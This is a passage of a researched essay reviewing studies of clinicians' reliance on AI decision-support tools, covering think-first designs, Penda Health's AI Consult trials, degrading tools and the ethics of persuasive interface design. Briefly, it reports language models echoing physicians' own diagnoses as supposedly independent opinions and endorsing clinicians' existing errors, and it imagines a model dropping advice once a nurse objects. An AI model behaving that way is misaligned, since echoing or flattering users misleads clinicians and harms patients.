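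The trial did not plant errors in the advice, so it can't show which order is better for catching them. It does show that second opinions can do harm as well as good. Physicians' scores for diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. (The order might also matter more if a tool's reliability fell while people were using it.)

Committing first also creates a problem with language models, because the doctor's answer can influence the model's. The physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Instructions to disregard the physician's view did not reliably prevent this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes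 the same influence, which its title indicates can be helpful or harmful.

A doctor who sees the AI agree with her may take this as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own answer. The software could avoid this by sending the AI only the case, and adding the doctor's answer after the AI has produced its own.

Doctors can commit to a diagnosis first and still accept an AI's advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's evidence ended up agreeing closely with the AI, while six physicians who used it throughout agreed less. Three of the six were residents, so seniority might explain some of the difference. Written evidence may also give doctors a reason to reconsider a diagnosis, while a flag and a percentage may not.

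Letting doctors choose whether to request advice doesn't by itself protect them from wrong advice either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, and the group that received answers with planted errors performed significantly worse than the other group. Both groups had the same choice, so the trial doesn't show whether advice on request is safer than advice that appears automatically.

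### Material to explore

A tool can also give clinicians more than a single verdict to examine. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which estimates the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It plots the patient's risk over time. Clinicians can select a test result, such as albumin, to see how it changed alongside the risk, and can compare the patient with others. A language model adds a written summary with advice.

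Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, ranging from students to chief physicians, each judged five past cases with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. With AICare, their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and their reported workload fell, and both changes were significant. Time per case was about the same.

The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, all at one nephrology department. Accuracy rose from 25 correct judgments in 40 (62.5%) to 29 (72.5%), but the rise was not statistically significant. The five senior clinicians went from 14 correct judgments in 25 to 20, and the three juniors went from 11 in 15 to 9. The sample is too small to establish that AICare helps experts or harms beginners.

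How clinicians used the tool may be more informative. In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, and more often moved between the patient's history and current results. Several used what they found to challenge the tool. One chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease when the record showed none. An interactive display can therefore expose errors to clinicians who inspect it closely, which the juniors did less often.

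Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to this sort of checking. If so, confidence should rise more when the tool is right than when it is wrong, but they did not report that comparison. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) examined this with a different tool. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

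### Pieces of information in place of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, take the idea further by treating a recommendation as only one of many things an AI could show. They call each separate piece of AI-derived information a reasoning cue. For patients with sepsis, they designed eight:

- the features that the patient shares with similar past patients
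- the features that are unusual
- the risk of an outcome, such as death
- whether that risk differs between treatments
- how often other clinicians chose a treatment for similar patients
- whether most of them chose the same one
- the mere mention of a possible treatment
- a recommended treatment

The researchers observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated patients. Each physician had a different combination of cues for three of the patients and no AI for the fourth.

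Some cues prompted the kind of thinking that designers hope for, with physicians using the AI's information without taking its advice. One patient's display listed a history of heart valve disease as unusual, although a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more evidence and decided that the heart could cope with extra fluid, which was the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

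But cues can also influence physicians without recommending anything. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine did. One of the six physicians without AI considered them. Other physicians abandoned a plan after seeing that few clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. Following earlier clinicians is sensible if they were right, but it would also spread any mistake that most of them made.

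Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any cue led to better decisions. They propose testing the same display with one cue removed at a time, which would at least show which cues change what doctors do. Replacing a recommendation with separate cues is a way to widen doctors' thinking, but there is no evidence yet that it helps them reject wrong advice.

### When extra resistance is worth having

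Forcing designs make people reject more wrong advice, but mostly by making them harder to persuade. Whether that improves overall accuracy depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. With those effects, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 21% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong 25% of the time, so overall accuracy barely changed.

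For the veterinary radiologists, the corresponding threshold is about 33%. Their tool was wrong on roughly 6% of all findings, so making them commit first probably lowered their accuracy slightly. The threshold would be lower if following bad advice did more harm than ignoring good advice. If following bad advice were three times as harmful, and forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, forcing would be worthwhile once the tool was wrong more than about 8% of the time.

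This suggests using forcing selectively. Suppose a tool produces 800 high-confidence outputs, of which 4% are wrong, and 200 low-confidence outputs, of which 40% are wrong. If forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, making clinicians think first about all 1,000 outputs would lose about 44 correct decisions and gain 21. Making them do so only for the 200 low-confidence outputs would lose 6 and gain 15, and would interrupt them a fifth as often. As with confidence scores, the gain would be smaller if clinicians also found those 200 cases hard.

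## Does experience with a tool correct misplaced trust?

Making clinicians think first affects one decision at a time. Clinicians who start out trusting a tool too much or too little might correct themselves over months of use, as they see results. A nurse who treats a green readmission score as proof that a patient is safe will see some of those patients come back, and a doctor who ignores red scores may notice how often those scores were right.

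For experience to correct misplaced trust, clinicians have to find out how their cases ended, see a pattern in the outcomes, attribute it to the tool and change what they do. At Duke the process often fails at the first step, because the team that discharges a patient may never learn that the patient returned. Experimenters can supply the outcomes themselves and test whether the other steps follow.

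### A run of good advice

Early experience can mislead. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
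|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did somewhat better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from incorrect suggestions because it also includes any benefit from correct ones. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the simulated system also had a high error rate.

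Professional experience mattered in a smaller study too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Experience with the task evidently helps, but these results don't show whether experience with the tool does.

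### Outcomes that contradict the tool

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians direct evidence that an AI was wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

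The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
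|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels produced results that seemed to confirm them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them received a drug that worked. The average physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A hospital that gives extra help mainly to patients its tool selects could be misled in the same way.

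This excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where the average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered at the same rate. Physicians still rated the useless drug as moderately effective for these patients. In both experiments, their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug by those recoveries without accounting for the patients who recovered untreated.

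Vinas and her co-authors acknowledge that trusting the labels might have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and might have assumed that someone had validated the AI. But the instructions said that the drug's effectiveness was unproven, so they had no such reason to believe that it worked. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the treatment, so a hospital could not have used a survey of those attitudes to find the staff most likely to be misled.

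### A tool that gets worse without warning

Clinicians may also start with well-placed trust in a tool that later deteriorates. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

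Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They caught some of the tool's errors, scoring well above it once it began to fail, but they did worse than people working unaided. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the tool was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite.

Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) reported noticing that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

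Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and this did not help. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided accuracy stayed stable, but their confidence in it dropped before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the tool disagreed. If so, experience made trust worse, because participants blamed their own hearing for disagreements that were evidence against the tool.

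The published procedure includes no feedback on the right answers, so participants had only their own hearing to judge by. The decline was also unusually steep and fast. Clinicians might have longer to notice a real fault, but it might also be subtler, and they would have other work to do.

### Feedback after every case

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that gave clinicians clear feedback on every decision. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. After accepting or rejecting each recommendation, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong.

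Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. At these rates, they judged the advice correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is better than guessing. Even before they saw the feedback, they trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they often accepted advice that they trusted less.

Their rejection of bad advice did not obviously improve with practice. Every participant saw four correct recommendations before the first wrong one, which 28 of the 68 (41%) accepted. Over the other ten wrong recommendations, after participants had learned that the AI could fail, the average was 51%. The cases differed, so some of the later errors may have been more convincing. Trust fell over time in one set of cases but not in the other. (The second set had a 45-second limit, and the researchers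 counted 50 missing answers there as rejections.)

After 20 cases, an attentive nurse could work out that the AI is wrong about half the time, but she couldn't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations to reject. Feedback would help more if it showed which kinds of case the tool gets wrong. Choudhury and colleagues cite other experiments in which people's trust did respond to a tool's accuracy and was hard to rebuild after a poor start.

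Clinicians need feedback because they can't reliably judge from their own confidence whether a tool is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 clinicians and trainees decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. A tool underlined sentences in each child's notes that matched diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' confidence averaged 1.40 when the suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. When the tool was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

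One child's notes mistakenly still included a sentence stating that he had autism. The tool suggested that he did not, but only two of the six people who saw its suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the notes alone. These numbers are tiny, and each person used the tool on only two cases, so the study can't show whether people learn over time. It does suggest that clinicians need to check the tool even when they don't feel unsure.

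### A traffic light in Nairobi

Clinicians in real clinics can learn about a tool over months and from their colleagues. The fullest record of this learning comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and an internship but are not physicians. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to comment on their notes.

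In the tool's first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to request comments. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians at first feared that the tool would replace them, but training, help from colleagues and software improvements won many of them over. Of the ratings clinicians gave the tool's responses, 99.5% were a thumbs-up.

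Those ratings are a poor guide to safety. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the same period and judged that the tool had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of those visits (58%), but acted on only 22% of the advice that would have made care safer.

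Clinicians may have seemed to favor bad advice because following it often required no change of plan. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the tool had often endorsed a mistaken test or treatment already in the clinician's notes, whereas helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. Some of the ratings were also debatable, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns. Even so, when the tool endorses a mistake, the clinician loses a chance to catch it.

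Confident clinicians tended not to press the button, so Penda made the second version automatic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and shows one of three signals:

- A green tick means that the tool has no concerns.
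- A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. At first the tool checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The tick solved that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the treatment is right. Among visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green, independent physicians found a treatment error in 34%, compared with 68% where it was red.

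### How clinicians came to heed the red alerts

Penda switched on the new version for about half its clinicians in January 2025. For the rest, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the signals it would have given without showing them. This made it possible to see what difference showing the signals made.

At first, clinicians who saw the tool's pop-ups resolved hardly more problems than those who didn't, with 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ending with a red alert unresolved. Penda then sped up the software, appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Among those who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study.

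There is also some evidence of learning. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but not among those who didn't. Clinicians could have achieved this by writing notes that satisfied the software, but physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in its users' notes. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees were co-authors.

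These clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that the tool flags, which is a valuable skill but a different one from recognising the tool's own mistakes. Penda's main measure did nothing to encourage the second skill, because it counted every unresolved red alert against the clinician, even those she was right to overrule. Such a measure will do more good than harm if most alerts are sound, but it will still put pressure on a clinician who has spotted a bad one.

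### What the trial could and couldn't measure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. Their cluster-randomized trial, which ran from April to July 2025, randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, and about half of the officers had the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

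Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and their results make an effect that large unlikely.

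The tool improved the notes. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in them, and they linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

The trial cannot be used to judge whether the traffic light was a good way to present the advice, because clinicians in the comparison group had no AI at all. It tested the model's knowledge, the colours, the compulsory pop-up and the timing together, so the same odds ratio could result from mediocre advice displayed well or excellent advice displayed poorly. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for any display to make a visible difference. Some clinicians in the comparison group had also probably used AI Consult before and may have kept what they learned from it.

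The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts is better evidence about reliance. Experts considered 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought their response was justified in only 28%. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians used it too little, and a pop-up that gets them to click may not get them to do more.

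To isolate the effect of the cue, researchers would have to show the same advice in different ways, for example with a pop-up for some clinicians and a bell for others, and compare how each group responded to good and bad advice. This would be difficult because bad advice is rare. Only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so a sample of that size would leave about 21 for each display. Simulated cases with planted errors would be a more practical start.

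### Feedback and monitoring that might help

Clinicians who are free to overrule a tool may not be able to tell when they should, and the experiments give little reason to expect that practice alone will teach them. Yet developers often present the clinician as the safeguard. Penda's clinicians, for instance, made every final decision. A developer who invites clinicians to rely on a tool and counts on them to notice when it fails is expecting them to do what most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants could not.

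Part of the problem is that a doctor may see too few outcomes to notice when a tool becomes less accurate. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and a doctor learns the outcome of 20 cases. She should expect two errors at 90% accuracy and four at 80%. But she would see four or more errors 13% of the time at 90%, and two or fewer 21% of the time at 80%, so she can't reliably tell whether accuracy has fallen. A hospital that pools 1,000 cases would expect 100 errors at 90% and 200 at 80%, a difference it could hardly miss.

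That is a good reason for hospitals and developers to do the monitoring, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend. They can also check whether a tool is failing one group of patients, a pattern that no single doctor would see often enough to notice. But someone has to actually do these checks. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it and found it was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

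Clinicians still need to hear the results, but the experiment with the useless drug suggests that showing them outcomes one patient at a time works poorly. A short table of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label might work better, because clinicians could see side by side the rates that the physicians failed to compare in their heads. Feedback on a clinician's own decisions should count the bad advice she rejected as well as the good advice she followed. Penda's coaching shows that comparison with colleagues can change behaviour, so it matters which behaviour the hospital compares.

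Practice cases could show clinicians where a tool fails before they use it with patients. *Do as AI say* proposes that new users first work through a library of cases selected to demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could repeat the exercise after each update. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could backfire, though, if staff believe that agreeing with the AI is legally safer. These studies did not test whether any of these measures helps clinicians reject more bad advice.

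Long experience with a tool may also weaken the skill clinicians need to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the drop, but a hospital that expects its doctors to catch a tool's mistakes should occasionally test how well they do without it.

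## When does designing for trust become manipulation?

Clinicians rarely learn from practice alone when to overrule a tool, so how designers influence them matters a lot. Designers can show them evidence, but can also use a friendly face, an alarming colour or a delay. Philosophers disagree about which of these influences are manipulative and about what makes manipulation wrong. The second disagreement matters when the influence would help patients.

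### Partners in reasoning

*Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology* (Nickel and Spahn, 2012) discusses devices designed to change behaviour, such as the blinking light that prompts a driver to fasten her seatbelt. It borrows a distinction from discourse ethics, a tradition associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In symmetrical communication, each side can weigh the other's reasons, object to them and perhaps change the other's mind. In asymmetrical communication, the recipient cannot reply. This is harmless when it only conveys information, as a road sign does. But someone who uses it to change another person's behaviour treats her as an instrument, because her agreement no longer matters.

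Persuasion falls somewhere in between, so Nickel and Spahn add a "sincerity requirement" that the technology serve a value the user holds or would in principle accept. A readmission banner that helps a nurse protect frail patients meets this requirement, but it may not if the hospital has quietly tuned it to free up beds.

Designers usually try to meet the requirement by guessing users' values in advance. Nickel and Spahn point out that the designer must then foresee every situation, while the user can't respond or test whether the device reflects her priorities. They prefer devices that adapt to what users tell them.

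### Indifference to reasons

Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, looks at why the designer chose a particular means of influence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, first rejects three popular tests:

- Manipulation is hidden influence. But an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies can manipulate buyers who know exactly what the smell is for.
- Manipulation bypasses rational deliberation. But so does taking a credible colleague's word for something, which is usually sensible.
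- Manipulation is an attempt to trick someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion. This fits fraud, but misses people who manipulate others without meaning to.

In Klenk's own view, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She is manipulating the voters even if her arguments are good, because she cares only whether they work.

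Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often impossible to find when an algorithm selects what people see. Klenk's answer is to look at what a feature is for. A list of videos to watch next, for example, exists to keep people watching, whatever its programmers intended.

The harder problem is that Klenk's test may count too many influences as manipulation. He mentions dressing up for a job interview as an influence that doesn't seem manipulative, yet most applicants wear a suit because it works. He acknowledges that his view still needs to explain more clearly what it means to reveal reasons.

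### A friendly assistant

Suppose a discharge tool appears as "Maya", who smiles, greets the nurse by name and says that the patient in bed 4 is ready to go home. The nurse knows that Maya is software and that the smile is meant to win her over. The influence isn't hidden, but like the smell of cookies, it may still be manipulative.

A conversational tool looks more like a partner in reasoning than a coloured cell does. *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) argues that this resemblance is misleading, because a doctor who disagrees with a decision-support tool can't exchange arguments with it as she could with another doctor. The paper is mainly about image analysis, and a language model can now answer objections. But a model that drops its advice as soon as the nurse objects, or just repeats her own view,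 still isn't giving her a second opinion.

On Klenk's test, it matters why the developer chose a human-like assistant. A voice might help to reveal reasons by letting a surgeon with gloved hands ask for the evidence behind a warning. But if the developer gave the assistant a smile only because nurses then accepted more of its advice, the smile is manipulative. It is harder to defend than an interview suit, which at least suggests that the applicant takes the job seriously. The assistant's smile gives nurses no information about whether a patient is well enough to leave.

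### A fluent explanation that doesn't describe the model

*AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) quotes an earlier paper, co-written by Gerke, that uses the term "fool's gold" for explanations generated after the model has answered, because they give people a false impression that they understand the model.

A developer who knows this and still labels the text "How the AI decided" is tricking the doctor. A developer who never checked doesn't intend to trick anyone, but by Klenk's test the text is still manipulative if the developer included it because it raised acceptance, without caring whether it gave doctors reasons.

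Some of these texts contain good reasons. "Kidney function has fallen by a third since Monday" is a reason to lower a dose even if the model never used that result. It would be honest and useful under the heading "Points to consider". It becomes misleading when the screen presents it as the model's reasoning, because the doctor may think she has checked the model when she has only checked the patient's chart.

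Even an accurate explanation may be manipulative. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) discusses the FICO score, which most US lenders use to judge borrowers. Another philosopher, Wang, had argued that publishing the factors behind the score leads people to accept its standards uncritically, which benefits lenders. Klenk thinks true disclosures like these can manipulate people if whoever makes them doesn't care whether they reveal reasons. A vendor that published a model's accuracy only where the figure increased sales would be doing something similar.

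### A red banner and a forced pause

Like the seatbelt light, a red "high risk" banner both informs the doctor and urges her to act. She can't dispute it, though a hospital could add a way to record an objection and send it to whoever sets the cut-off. If red has a stated meaning, such as the top quarter of scores, it gives her a reason to look at the patient. But suppose the designers tried amber and red for the same scores and kept red solely because more doctors clicked on it. That choice is manipulative on Klenk's view, although the screen might look identical to one whose designers chose red to inform doctors.

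A reviewer therefore can't detect this kind of manipulation from a screenshot. Klenk tentatively suggests comparing the method used with the one someone would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. For a banner, the reviewer would need the design records, including which alternatives the team rejected and why.

Although a forced pause gives no reasons, it gives the clinician time to find some. She may well agree that she should look at the film before accepting a machine's reading of it. If she does, the pause meets the sincerity requirement, even though she can't contest it while it lasts.

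The wording can still make a pause deceptive. In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues used a waiting message to tell participants that the delay was due to AI processing, but the AI was only simulated. "Take 30 seconds to look for yourself" would have been honest, though the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well.

It also matters which choice the pause delays. Klenk considers the "roach motel", a website design that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, manipulative even when customers can see what is happening. A tool that lets doctors accept advice with one click but demands a written justification for rejecting it works in a similar way. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. To override the flag, the endocrinologist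 must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. This burden may arise without anyone intending to increase acceptance, but a designer who knows about it can make overriding easier.

### The case for nudging clinicians towards caution

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke want designers to deliberately nudge clinicians, which means steering them towards a choice while leaving them free to make another, for example by changing how information is framed. They argue that nearly everyone is an imperfect user of AI. When decisions are urgent and uncertain, people defer to authority, copy their colleagues or stick with the default. Training may help, but it is unclear which biases to teach clinicians about, or whether clinicians should be responsible for correcting their own. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke would therefore build the correction into the interface. A tool that estimates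 a patient's chance of surviving a year after a procedure might include brief questions or a checklist to make the doctor consider more than the estimate.

A nudge that directs the doctor's attention to reasons is easier to defend than a friendly face, and it still leaves her free to follow the tool. Every interface influences her somehow, so a designer who refuses to nudge leaves her with whatever influence the existing layout happens to have.

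But encouraging clinicians to doubt a tool is also nudging, which Kostick-Quenet and Gerke acknowledge critics regard as a possible form of manipulation. They also acknowledge that under-reliance can harm patients as well as over-reliance, but single out over-reliance as the danger that interfaces should counter. This makes sense when a tool is often wrong or clinicians accept nearly everything it suggests, but less sense for the dermatologists who ignored nine in ten of the corrections they needed.

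If forcing people to think first had the same effects in a clinic as in the meal experiment, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented unless the tool was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The extra mistakes would affect patients, who had no say in whether their doctors should be more cautious.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke say that developers shouldn't decide alone how to trade one kind of mistake against the other, and that the values at stake vary with the tool. A pause that suits a cancer diagnosis could be dangerous in a resuscitation room.

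### When distrust costs patients

The best argument for encouraging more trust comes from people who would rather have AI work without doctors. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI working alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors assisted by AI at cognitive tasks, including taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They say that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who steps in to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

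*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI, but lowered it when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

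Emanuel and his colleagues blame deskilling and algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

The argument for cues that work without giving reasons rests on algorithm aversion. The honest approach is to tell doctors how accurate the tool is, but the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew its accuracy and still barely changed their minds. If a smiling face persuades doctors when evidence doesn't, a designer who refuses to use the face keeps her conscience clear but leaves patients worse off.

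The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. In June 2026 it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes his reply that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

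Whyte also criticises the evidence. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his objections that many of the studies were simulations, that many were not blinded, and that some don't support the thesis. He also cites research in which most patients couldn't communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler respond to that research in Robert Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They say that it tested laypeople relaying someone else's symptoms, not patients describing their own. They point instead to 461 real visits in which an AI questioned the patients itself. Doctors who could see its treatment recommendations still made worse ones. (Access isn't the same as use, however, so the doctors may have missed some of the advice instead of rejecting it.)

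Wachter, a physician, accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way, but thinks Emanuel and his co-authors undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. That is a good reason to keep doctors involved in care, but it doesn't show that a doctor should overrule a tool that is usually right when she is wrong. The AMA's position also leaves this question open, because a doctor can be essential for discussing whether a frail patient wants surgery and still do harm by second-guessing the scan.

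### Do good results justify the cue?

Klenk's test doesn't settle whether a manipulative cue is ever justified, because people can manipulate others for good ends. If the smiling face saved lives, some would think a small affront to the doctor's judgment was worth it. Doctors are there to serve patients, and many might agree if asked.

The face is a problem because it would be just as persuasive if the tool got worse. Suppose it persuades pharmacists to accept ten extra suggestions out of every hundred. If 95% of the tool's suggestions are right, nearly all of those ten will be right. If an update lowers the figure to 70%, about three of them will be wrong. An up-to-date accuracy figure on the screen would give pharmacists a reason to be more careful after such an update. The face also doesn't help a pharmacist explain her decision to a patient.

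A hospital could prevent harmful overrides more openly. It could publish its own comparison of doctors and the tool, then make the tool's answer the default for a particular task and review the exceptions. For some tasks it could let the tool act alone, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect. Doctors and patients could challenge either policy. If the hospital instead uses charm to get doctors to accept nearly all of the tool's answers, it makes much the same change without admitting it and leaves doctors only nominally in charge. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop already shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

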